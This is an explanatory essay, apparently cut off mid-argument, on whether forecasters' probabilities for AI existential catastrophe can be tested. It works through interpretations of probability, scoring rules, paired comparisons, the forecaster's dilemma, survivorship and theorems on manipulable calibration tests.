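# Can probability estimates for unprecedented AI outcomes be tested?

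## What does a probability mean for something that has never happened?

Researchers and forecasters regularly publish probabilities for unprecedented outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI). These include the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the estimates come from surveys and from forecasting tournaments, in which participants give percentages that the organisers later compare with events. People cite them in arguments about regulation and research funding, although critics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they are too unreliable for that use. Weather forecasters earn trust in their percentages by issuing thousands of them, but a forecast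 of human extinction can be tested only once, and nobody would be left to record the result if extinction occurred.

The estimates also differ widely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why. Eleven were sceptical of the danger. Nine of these were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and two were domain experts, specialists in AI or existential risk. The other eleven, all domain experts, were worried. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%, roughly 170 times as much. The medians at the outset had been 0.10% and 25%, so neither side had moved far, even though each could summarise the other's case well. Both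 groups were estimating the same event, which the study defined as extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or world population below one million, for at least a million years.

Neither 0.12% nor 20% is a prediction that the catastrophe will happen or that it won't, so what it would mean for either median to be wrong depends on what a probability measures.

### Frequency, propensity and belief

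The frequency interpretation defines a probability as a proportion, so the chance that a smoker dies before 80 is the share of smokers who do. The past cases used to calculate the proportion are called the reference class. This interpretation fails for one-off events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person.

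A forecaster can still treat the probability as a frequency by putting the single case into a class, but the probability then depends on the class chosen. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that the same man has one chance of dying within a given period as a member of his age group and another as a member of his occupation. He advised using the narrowest class that still has enough cases for reliable statistics. This works for life insurance but helps little with AI. The sceptics recruited by Rosenberg and colleagues relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. Both are real patterns in the past, but counting more cases will not settle which of them the present century belongs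 to.

The propensity reading treats a probability as a physical tendency of a situation to produce a result. A radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years, and we naturally think of this as a fact about the atom itself, whatever other atoms do. Popper adopted this reading in the 1950s, partly to make sense of such single cases in quantum physics. If the present world has a definite tendency towards catastrophe, at most one of the two medians matches it. Physicists learn about one radium atom by watching many others in the same condition, but we can observe only one twenty-first century. The philosopher Donald Gillies therefore objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable, and so "metaphysical rather than scientific".

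The remaining interpretation is that a probability is a degree of belief, which is what people in a survey report, whatever they hope their beliefs are tracking. Someone who believes in an event to degree 20% would regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs, though a ticket on extinction would be hard to cash. This interpretation works for one-off events, but it makes it difficult to judge whether a probability is right. The most permissive school, which follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti, requires only that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability and change in the prescribed way when evidence arrives. Both 0.12% and 20% can meet that requirement. Ordinary beliefs must be true as well as consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that on this view degrees of belief have no counterpart to truth.

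Frank Ramsey, who helped to found the subjective theory of probability, suggested that degrees of belief should match actual frequencies. For example, he thought the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard requires many cases of the same kind.

### When an observation counts against a probability

Even with many cases to observe, no observation strictly contradicts a probability. This was a serious problem for Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could contradict it. He conceded that probability statements are "impervious to strict falsification". For example, if a coin is fair, the probability that it lands heads twenty times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Because that probability is not zero, the run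 is consistent with the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and such a run is even expected in a long enough series of tosses. Only an infinite sequence of tosses could contradict the hypothesis, and nobody can observe one.

Physicists nevertheless reject probability hypotheses, and they usually know when to do it. Popper explained this as an agreement about method to treat extreme improbabilities as if the theory had ruled them out. Without such an agreement, a determined defender of a hypothesis could attribute anything to chance, and could even call the law of gravity a long run of coincidences among particles moving at random.

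Under Popper's rule, only a deviation that experimenters can reproduce counts against a probability hypothesis. He accepted that very improbable things happen. The molecules of a gas might for an instant all withdraw into one part of their container. But a physicist who saw this once could not make it happen again and could not rule out an error of observation, so the sighting would refute nothing. By that standard, neither median could ever be refuted, because an AI catastrophe would be a single unrepeatable observation, and so would a century without one. Popper allowed people to assign probabilities to single events as admissions of incomplete knowledge, provided they remembered that the underlying frequency statements "alone are empirically testable".

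An older rule, Cournot's principle, applies more widely. It is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician who wrote on probability in 1843. In the version Shafer (2006) defends in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, an event of small or zero probability will not happen if someone has singled it out in advance. Cournot, and later Paul Lévy, thought this principle was the only connection between probability theory and the world. The event must be singled out in advance because every particular order of heads and tails in twenty tosses is as improbable as twenty heads, so a one-in-a-million event occurs each time somebody tosses a coin twenty times. The result counts against the hypothesis that the coin is fair only if somebody named that order beforehand. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe easily meet this condition.

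Cournot's principle has a weak form, that improbable events happen rarely in repeated trials, and a strong form, that a specified improbable event will not happen on a particular trial. A one-off event needs the strong form, which requires a threshold for what counts as a small probability. The naturalist Buffon set it at one in 10,000 in 1777. In the twentieth century, Émile Borel proposed one in a million for human affairs and far smaller figures for terrestrial and cosmic ones. The sceptics' median of 0.12% is twelve times Buffon's threshold and 1,200 times Borel's for human affairs. If the catastrophe occurred, it would not refute their median under either threshold, although a statistician using the conventional 1% level would reject the estimate. The principle cannot refute the 20% median whatever happens, because 20% gives neither outcome a small probability, but that does not count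 in its favour.

Many philosophers and statisticians reject the principle. The Victorian logician John Venn thought it a common mistake to suppose that very unlikely things do not happen, and Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, whom Shafer (2024) quotes, call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy". The principle is surely false as a description of the world, but it is much harder to do without as a policy for deciding when to give up a hypothesis, and most statistical testing relies on something like it. Shafer has since recommended a test by betting, which avoids a fixed threshold. A sceptic bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, without ever risking bankruptcy, and the more the sceptic's stake multiplies, the worse the odds look.

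### Scoring a forecast

A question in a forecasting tournament needs a resolution, the point at which it gets a definite answer under rules written in advance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. It also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not qualify because the models had already been released.

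Once questions have resolved, the simplest check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 50 events and five of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

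Scoring rules reward sharper forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on a wet day and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on a dry one. The log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, and higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −0.22 on a wet day and −1.61 on a dry one.

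Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he or she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 20% and says so expects a score of 0.16; by saying 50% instead, the same person would expect 0.25.

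For rare events, the choice between the Brier score and the log score matters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event one chance in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998, while their log scores are −6.9 and −13.8. Anyone who cares about the difference between a small risk and a negligible one should want the log score, including its infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that occurs.

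### Four separate obstacles

All of this requires questions whose outcomes are known, and the usual objection is that AI catastrophe "has never happened". This objection combines four obstacles, which have different remedies and can occur separately. In the table, the lightning figure comes from titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, and the bottom row comes from Rosenberg and colleagues. The other figures are median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute survey.

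| Forecast | No reference class? | Low probability? | Long delay? | No surviving observer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning kills a given person (1 in 300,000) | No | Yes | No | No |
| A major government restricts an AI release by 2030 (50%) | Few precedents | No | No | No |
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 (62%) | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 (2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid) | Yes | On the 2% figure | Yes | No, unless it kills everyone |
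| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (0.12% or 20%) | Yes | On the 0.12% figure | Yes | Yes, in the case of extinction |

Even a large body of data may not provide a reference class. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the entire human population gives about a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would reduce the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to count, and they involve systems unlike the ones people fear.

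Testing a low probability requires many comparable cases. If a forecaster gives each event a 0.12% chance, it takes more than 800 forecasts before one event should be expected, compared with five at 20%. Where comparable cases are plentiful, as with lightning, forecasters can test such estimates by keeping records for long enough.

A long wait for the outcome can also make forecasts worse. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already think when the result is less likely to embarrass them. Definitions can make the wait far longer. Under the million-year clause in the 2023 study, a collapse that began in 2090 would not strictly qualify until the year 1,002,090.

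If humanity survives to 2101, anyone can mark the extinction question "no", but extinction would leave nobody to mark it "yes". Questions about catastrophes that spare most people can be marked either way, which is one reason to ask them.

### The number, the forecaster and the reasoning

Disputes about whether an estimate can be tested often become confused because people want to test different things. One person may want to test the number itself, by comparing an estimate such as 0.12% or 20% with what happens. Another may want to test the forecaster, by checking how accurate that person's other probabilities were. A third may want to test the reasoning, by checking the premises and the steps that led to the number.

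In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, and Trump won it. The result is at most weak evidence that the number was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. It is also only one of the many forecasts by which Silver can be judged. Silver reached his estimate by dividing the contest into six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to ignore the connection between stages, because a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones is more likely to survive the later ones. With an 80% chance at each stage, the same multiplication gives 26%. A critic could have raised this objection before anyone had voted.

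The three kinds of test can produce different results for the same estimate. Nine of the eleven sceptics behind the 0.12% estimate in the 2023 study were superforecasters, so most of them had passed a test of forecasters. But that test used questions that resolved within their working lives, and a good record on those questions supports the 0.12% only if the same skill also applies to questions about the end of the century.

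Tests of reasoning can be run without waiting until 2100. According to titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by that year, and the median answer was 2% when the survey asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of improbable events, such as death by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, smaller by a factor of 600,000. At least one of the two ways of asking must produce answers that are far off, and perhaps both do. The experiment can't show which, and it doesn't provide a better estimate.

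## What can a single outcome show about the estimate?

If 2101 arrives without an AI catastrophe, the people who gave catastrophe a low probability can claim some credit. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one estimate over another. It is the probability of the outcome on one estimate divided by its probability on the other. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study were 0.12% and 20%. The absence of a catastrophe has a probability of 99.88% on the lower estimate and 80% on the higher, so it favours the lower by 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1. Someone who had to choose between these two estimates, and initially found them equally credible, would end up about 56% confident in the lower one. Someone who began 90% confident in the higher one would still be 88% confident in it.

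A catastrophe would be far more informative. It would favour the higher estimate by 0.20/0.0012, or about 167 to 1, and would raise the undecided person's confidence in that estimate to 99.4%. Log scores give the same answer, because the gap between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

| Outcome by 2100 | Log score of 0.12% | Log score of 20% | Gap | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
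| No catastrophe | −0.001 | −0.223 | 0.222 | 1.25 to 1 for the lower estimate |
| Catastrophe | −6.725 | −1.609 | 5.116 | 167 to 1 for the higher estimate |

So the outcome that both groups think more likely would settle almost nothing, and the outcome that would nearly settle the matter might leave nobody to record it. (The study's definition of catastrophe also covers a collapse with up to a million survivors, who would have other things to do.)

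A more sophisticated statistic can't get more information out of a single observation. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, proved in 1933, shows that for any given rate of false alarms, a test based on the likelihood ratio has the best possible chance of detecting that a hypothesis is false. Suppose statisticians reject the 0.12% estimate if a catastrophe occurs. If that estimate is right, they will wrongly reject it only 0.12% of the time. But if 20% is right, they will fail to reject the lower estimate 80% of the time, and no test with so few false alarms can do better. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a proper score designed for rare events such as earthquakes. It gives the forecaster 1 − *q* whatever happens, where *q* is the forecast probability, and adds log *q* if the event occurs. On this score, the lower estimate would lead by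 0.2 after a century without a catastrophe and trail by 4.9 after a catastrophe, much as it does with the ordinary log score.

A century in which the outcome did not occur would support an estimate of one in a million slightly more than 0.12%, and an estimate of zero more still. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found the same problem with scores that count only the extreme end of a distribution. They drew samples of 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common, and compared a forecast that partly allowed for this with one that did not. When they set the threshold for "extreme" above every value in the sample, the forecast with the smaller probability of extremes scored better, although it was the worse forecast. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in forecasts of the average loss in a bank's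 worst cases. A test can show without further assumptions that the less cautious of two forecasters is worse, but it can show that the less cautious one is better only if the analyst assumes something about how large losses can get.

If centuries could be repeated, their outcomes could be used to test the estimates. Fourteen independent centuries without a catastrophe would favour an estimate of 0.12% over one of 20% by more than 20 to 1. Closer estimates would take much longer to tell apart. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) imagined a forecaster who always gives the favourite's true chance of winning, which is 89% in every election. After seven elections, or 28 years, this forecaster would have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who always says 50%. It would take 2,588 years to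 have the same chance of beating a rival who always says 85%.

### Can a track record reveal exaggerated small risks?

If one century cannot test the estimate, the forecaster's record on other questions may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such a record can't show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who puts extinction from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. The first might have the better overall record because of slightly better judgment on everyday questions, even while overstating every rare danger by orders of magnitude.

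Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of each event. The perfect forecaster always reports that probability. The cautious forecaster does the same, except that it reports 1% for anything less likely than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each forecaster must answer about a hundred million questions with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that the perfect one has the better average score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

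Let ε be the floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, the perfect forecaster's expected advantage is of order ε in log score and ε² in Brier score, so averaged over all questions it is of order ε² and ε³. Each forecaster's score also varies from question to question, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1, so the random error in an average over *N* questions is about √(0.1/*N*). For this error to be well below the advantage, *N* must be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or 10⁸ and 10¹² when ε is 0.01.

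These figures are rough. The actual variance is 0.25 for the log score and 0.04 for the Brier score, and the order-of-magnitude argument omits several constants. With the actual variances and the constants included, the test needs about two billion questions for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation therefore holds for the case they describe, and it understates the difficulty for the log score.

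But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the random variation then comes from which events each forecaster happened to face, and it is much larger than a small difference in skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different sets of events. A sensible organiser would give both forecasters the same questions and compare their scores on each one. The perfect and cautious forecasters give identical answers on about 99% of the questions, so the difference between their scores on those questions is zero and adds no noise.

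The rest of the calculation concerns events whose true probability *p* is below ε. If such an event doesn't happen, the perfect forecaster gains about ε − *p* in log score. If it does happen, the cautious forecaster gains log(ε/*p*). Weighting these by their probabilities and averaging over all questions gives the perfect forecaster a mean advantage of

ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4.

The variance of the gap comes almost entirely from the few events that happen. It is the average of *p*·log²(ε/*p*), which is also ε²/4. For the Brier score, the expected gap on a question is (ε − *p*)², which averages to ε³/3, and the variance is close to ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, *N* must be about 2.7 times the variance divided by the square of the mean.

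| Score | Mean advantage | Variance of the paired gap | Same questions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ε²/4 | ε²/4 | 10.8/ε², about 108,000 | About 2 billion |
| Brier | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 | 8.1/ε², about 81,000 | About 2 trillion |

Pairing therefore reduces the requirement to roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, so the Brier score is no longer at a large disadvantage. Only about 1,000 of those questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the others can be left out because they add nothing. The formula assumes that the total gap follows a bell curve, which is optimistic here because only about five of the 1,000 rare events would happen. A direct calculation for the log score gives about 140,000 questions, 1,400 of them with true probabilities below 1%.

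Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that result. So in principle, a few hundred to a thousand or so well-chosen questions would be enough to detect the overestimate that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

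### Obstacles that pairing leaves in place

Unlike real forecasters, the cautious forecaster in the thought experiment is perfect on every ordinary question. When two forecasters differ slightly on every question, chance can again hide which one is better. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated paired comparisons between a perfect forecaster and rivals with varying amounts of random error. A rival whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a statistical test found a significant difference less than half the time. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, found much smaller advantages over market prices in its simulations, and calculates that an 80% chance of detecting them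 requires 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

An organiser can avoid some of this noise by scoring only the questions on which both forecasters gave low probabilities. In the thought experiment, this requires about 10.8/ε questions, where ε is the probability floor. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.12% therefore raises the number of questions from about 1,100 to 9,000, but the number of events that must happen stays at about five. *Comparing tail forecasts* proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme losses and prices, where the effective sample size is the number of times an outcome falls outside the forecast range. As the events become rarer, the forecasters have to wait proportionally longer to collect enough of them.

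The questions must also be independent, and questions about AI in a single decade are unlikely to be. A sudden advance or a strict new law could change the answers to hundreds of them at once. Grimmer and colleagues show that when errors within an election are correlated, adding more states cannot reduce the uncertainty below a fixed level, so predictions for 50 states make election forecasts only a little easier to judge. By the same formula, if the scores on 1,000 questions have a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the questions provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

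Writing the questions is no longer the main difficulty. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to produce 1,499 questions in less than a week and to resolve them a few months later. They wanted questions without extreme base rates, and only a small fraction of the forecasts were below 2% or above 98%. About 29% of the events happened. Testing small probabilities would require a very different set of questions and more careful resolution. When an expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions, one event marked as having happened had not. At that rate, a set of 1,000 tail questions would contain about ten false events alongside the five real ones, enough to make the cautious forecaster look better.

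Organisers would also have to score rare events separately, because an overall average can hide how well forecasters predict them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves moderately on the even-chance questions gets a better score of about 0.10. Someone who used average Brier scores to choose an adviser on rare disasters would therefore pick the wrong forecaster.

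The problem is worse when the question is how large a disaster will be. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models in simulated worlds on yes-or-no questions and on matched questions about quantities. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions but worse on the quantities at long horizons, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. They did better again when the same quantity forecasts were converted to yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold, so the format of the questions did not cause the reversal. Their errors lay far above that threshold, where they could not affect a yes-or-no score.

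Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts with different tails, however large the difference. For example, a forecast of death tolls in which huge disasters are practically impossible can be mixed with a tiny share of another in which they are much more common. The mixture has the heavier tail however small that share is, and a small enough share brings its expected score as close as one likes to the original's. This result concerns the shape of a whole distribution, so a yes-or-no probability of 1% can still be tested against one of one in a million. But a good score on the sizes of ordinary accidents does not guarantee that a forecast is accurate about the largest ones.

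A person who does well on a thousand questions about unlikely floods, coups and factory fires has shown good judgment only about rare events of those kinds. Correcting Narayanan and Kapoor's arithmetic doesn't remove their objection that nothing in anyone's forecasting record resembles AI catastrophe closely enough.

### Grading forecasters only after disasters

People seldom check a forecaster's full record. After a disaster, they ask who predicted it. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over their failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. If the public examines forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good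 strategy, a problem that Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster, as a simulation of 10,000 observations shows. The "ideal" forecaster knows everything about each observation that can be known in advance. The "extremist" has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a huge error given that 95% of the observations lie below 1.64. Over all the observations, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Over the highest 5%, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Giving full probability distributions instead of single numbers doesn't fix this, because the extremist also gets the better log score when only those cases count.

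The same reversal appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that allowed for changing volatility had the best scores over the whole period. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, it usually scored worse than a much simpler model. On the high-inflation quarters alone, all four models even seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense. The dilemma depends on how predictable the events are. When the simulated ideal forecaster had enough advance information, it scored best on the extreme cases too. But forecasters have little advance information about AI catastrophe.

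Suppose a forecaster gives probability *q* to a disaster whose true probability is *p*, and the forecast is scored only if the disaster happens. The expected log score is then *p* log *q*, which is highest at *q* = 1 whatever *p* is. The log score is therefore no longer proper, because the forecaster does best by reporting certainty instead of *p*.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. In his example, a supermarket manager who looks only at products that sold nothing on a given day will find that every forecast was too high, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because sales forecasts are never negative. The manager should instead take all the products with a forecast of ten sales and check whether they sold ten on average. Similarly, to judge a person who has warned of a 10% chance of an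 AI disaster, one should collect all of that person's 10% warnings, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true. For the same reason, the paired test above can legitimately select questions to which both forecasters gave low probabilities.

### Extinction and the missing observer

Extinction reverses the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasts can be graded only if people survive. If *p* is the true probability of extinction and *q* is the forecast, the expected log score that a forecaster can receive is (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0. A forecaster who cared only about reputation would therefore put the risk at zero, and no observation that people could make would prove the forecast wrong.

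Survival may not count as evidence, because only survivors can observe it. If a thousand planets like ours each ran a 20% risk of extinction over a century, about 800 would still have historians at the end of it. If the risk were 0.12%, about 999 would. An outsider who could count the surviving planets could easily tell the two risks apart, but the historians on any one of them would see only that their own species had survived, whichever the risk was. On one view, this means survival is not evidence for either estimate. Anyone who can check the record is certain to find that their species survived, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, not the 1.25 to 1 calculated earlier. On the other view, 1.25 to 1 is correct, because people who wrote down both estimates in 2023 were not guaranteed to have readers in 2101, and those readers were more likely to exist if the lower estimate was right.

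The second view seems more natural for a forecast published in advance, because forecasters can describe both outcomes beforehand and say what each would imply. For a single century, the choice between the views makes little difference, since ignoring survival as evidence loses a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25. The choice matters much more when people cite a long stretch of survival as proof of safety, because fourteen centuries of survival would be strong evidence on the second view but no evidence on the first.

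### Warnings that change the outcome

If the century passes without a catastrophe, even a survivor with a complete record may not be able to tell whether the estimate was right, because a forecast can affect the event it describes. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that probabilistic election forecasts make people more certain of the result and reduce turnout. If it is mainly the favourite's supporters who stay at home, publishing a high chance of victory lowers that chance. Warnings about AI are usually meant to make the outcome they describe less likely in the same way. If governments and companies act on a 20% estimate and no catastrophe follows, sceptics will say there was never any danger and the worried group will say the warning worked. It is also possible that the precautions did nothing and the catastrophe failed to happen by chance,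 which had an 80% probability if the estimate was right.

Survival is even weaker evidence when it is unclear whether an estimate allows for future precautions. Suppose the worried group's 20% assumes no new precautions, and the world then adopts some that cut the risk to 2%. The probability of survival on their view is now 98%, so surviving the century favours the sceptics by only 0.9988/0.98, or 1.02 to 1. If the 20% already allowed for the precautions people were likely to take, the ratio of 1.25 to 1 applies. Published estimates often don't make clear which the forecaster meant.

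A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the difficulty with asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so an estimate of the chance of impact is lower if it includes their efforts. It would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme because that estimate was close to zero, since the programme is part of the reason it is so low. An estimate for asteroids can exclude human action, but the danger from AI comes from human action, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a product that people will buy. The commenter concluded that AI risk has no well-defined baseline without mitigation, and that this makes the whole probabilistic approach useless.

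That conclusion is too strong, because a forecaster can name a specific precaution and give one probability for a world that adopts it and another for a world that doesn't. A pair such as 2% and 20% would at least show how much credit the forecaster would give the precaution for a quiet century, and would stop the forecaster from deciding afterwards which world the estimate was about. But the world will either adopt the precaution or not, so at most one of the two probabilities can be compared with an outcome. The difference between them, which is the effect the forecaster claims for the precaution, will never be observed.

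## Could a forecaster who knows nothing pass the tests?

The tests described so far assume that forecasters report what they believe. Someone who wants a reputation for expertise might instead choose whatever numbers will pass. Economists have studied since the 1990s whether a test could catch such a person, and they have proved that a very large class of tests could not.

Their work starts from a result on calibration that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982. Consider someone who forecasts rain every day for years. Dawid showed that a forecaster who announces the true probability each day, knowing how the earlier days turned out, will almost certainly be well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any process that produces the weather, even if the chance of rain changes with the season and the previous day's weather, so a single record can mix very different kinds of events.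 It also means that a true expert hardly ever fails a long calibration test. Pomatto (2021) explains in *Testable forecasts* that this same property also lets an impostor pass.

### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather follows a fixed rule, and an opponent who controls the weather knows the rule. The opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

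Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra discovered that a forecaster who randomises in the right way each day will end up calibrated whatever the opponent does, as long as the opponent can't see that day's random choice before setting the weather. They wrote up the result in 1991 but didn't publish it until 1998. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected it on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

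Hart's own proof treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker". A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could easily be calibrated by announcing each day's chance of rain, rounded to a convenient figure. Even a rainmaker who rolls dice gives each day a definite chance. The forecaster doesn't know the strategy, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, makes this knowledge unnecessary. The theorem covers games in which two players each have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. If one player has a reply to every strategy of the other that achieves a certain result, then that player also has a single random strategy that achieves it against all of them. This inference isn't valid in ordinary logic, because, as Hart points out, every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children.

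Hart also calculates that after *N*³ days, the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*. This error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, weighted by how often the forecaster used each forecast. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most ten percentage points takes 1,000 days, and guaranteeing one point takes a million days. An error of one point would still be too large to distinguish 0.12% from 1%.

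### Why a stricter test does not help

Calibration is a weak requirement, but a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass some tests that ask for more. Pomatto describes a test that compares the forecaster with a benchmark. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and the benchmark gives 50% to each, so that all 1,024 possible sequences of answers are equally likely. The forecaster announces a probability for every sequence, and passes if the actual sequence gets a higher probability than the benchmark gave it. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it a probability of zero, and give each of the others slightly more than the benchmark does. The forecaster then fails only if the sequence given zero is the actual one, so the chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024.

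The margin of victory is only about 0.1%. If the tester required a larger one, an expert who correctly believed that every question was close to a coin toss would fail.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends far beyond these examples, and *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the proof to any test with a fixed amount of data. In that paper, a tester, Alice, examines a self-declared expert, Bob. Before any data arrive, Bob announces a theory, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. Alice has already decided which sequences count as consistent with each theory. She requires only that the true theory, whatever it is, pass with high probability, say 95%.

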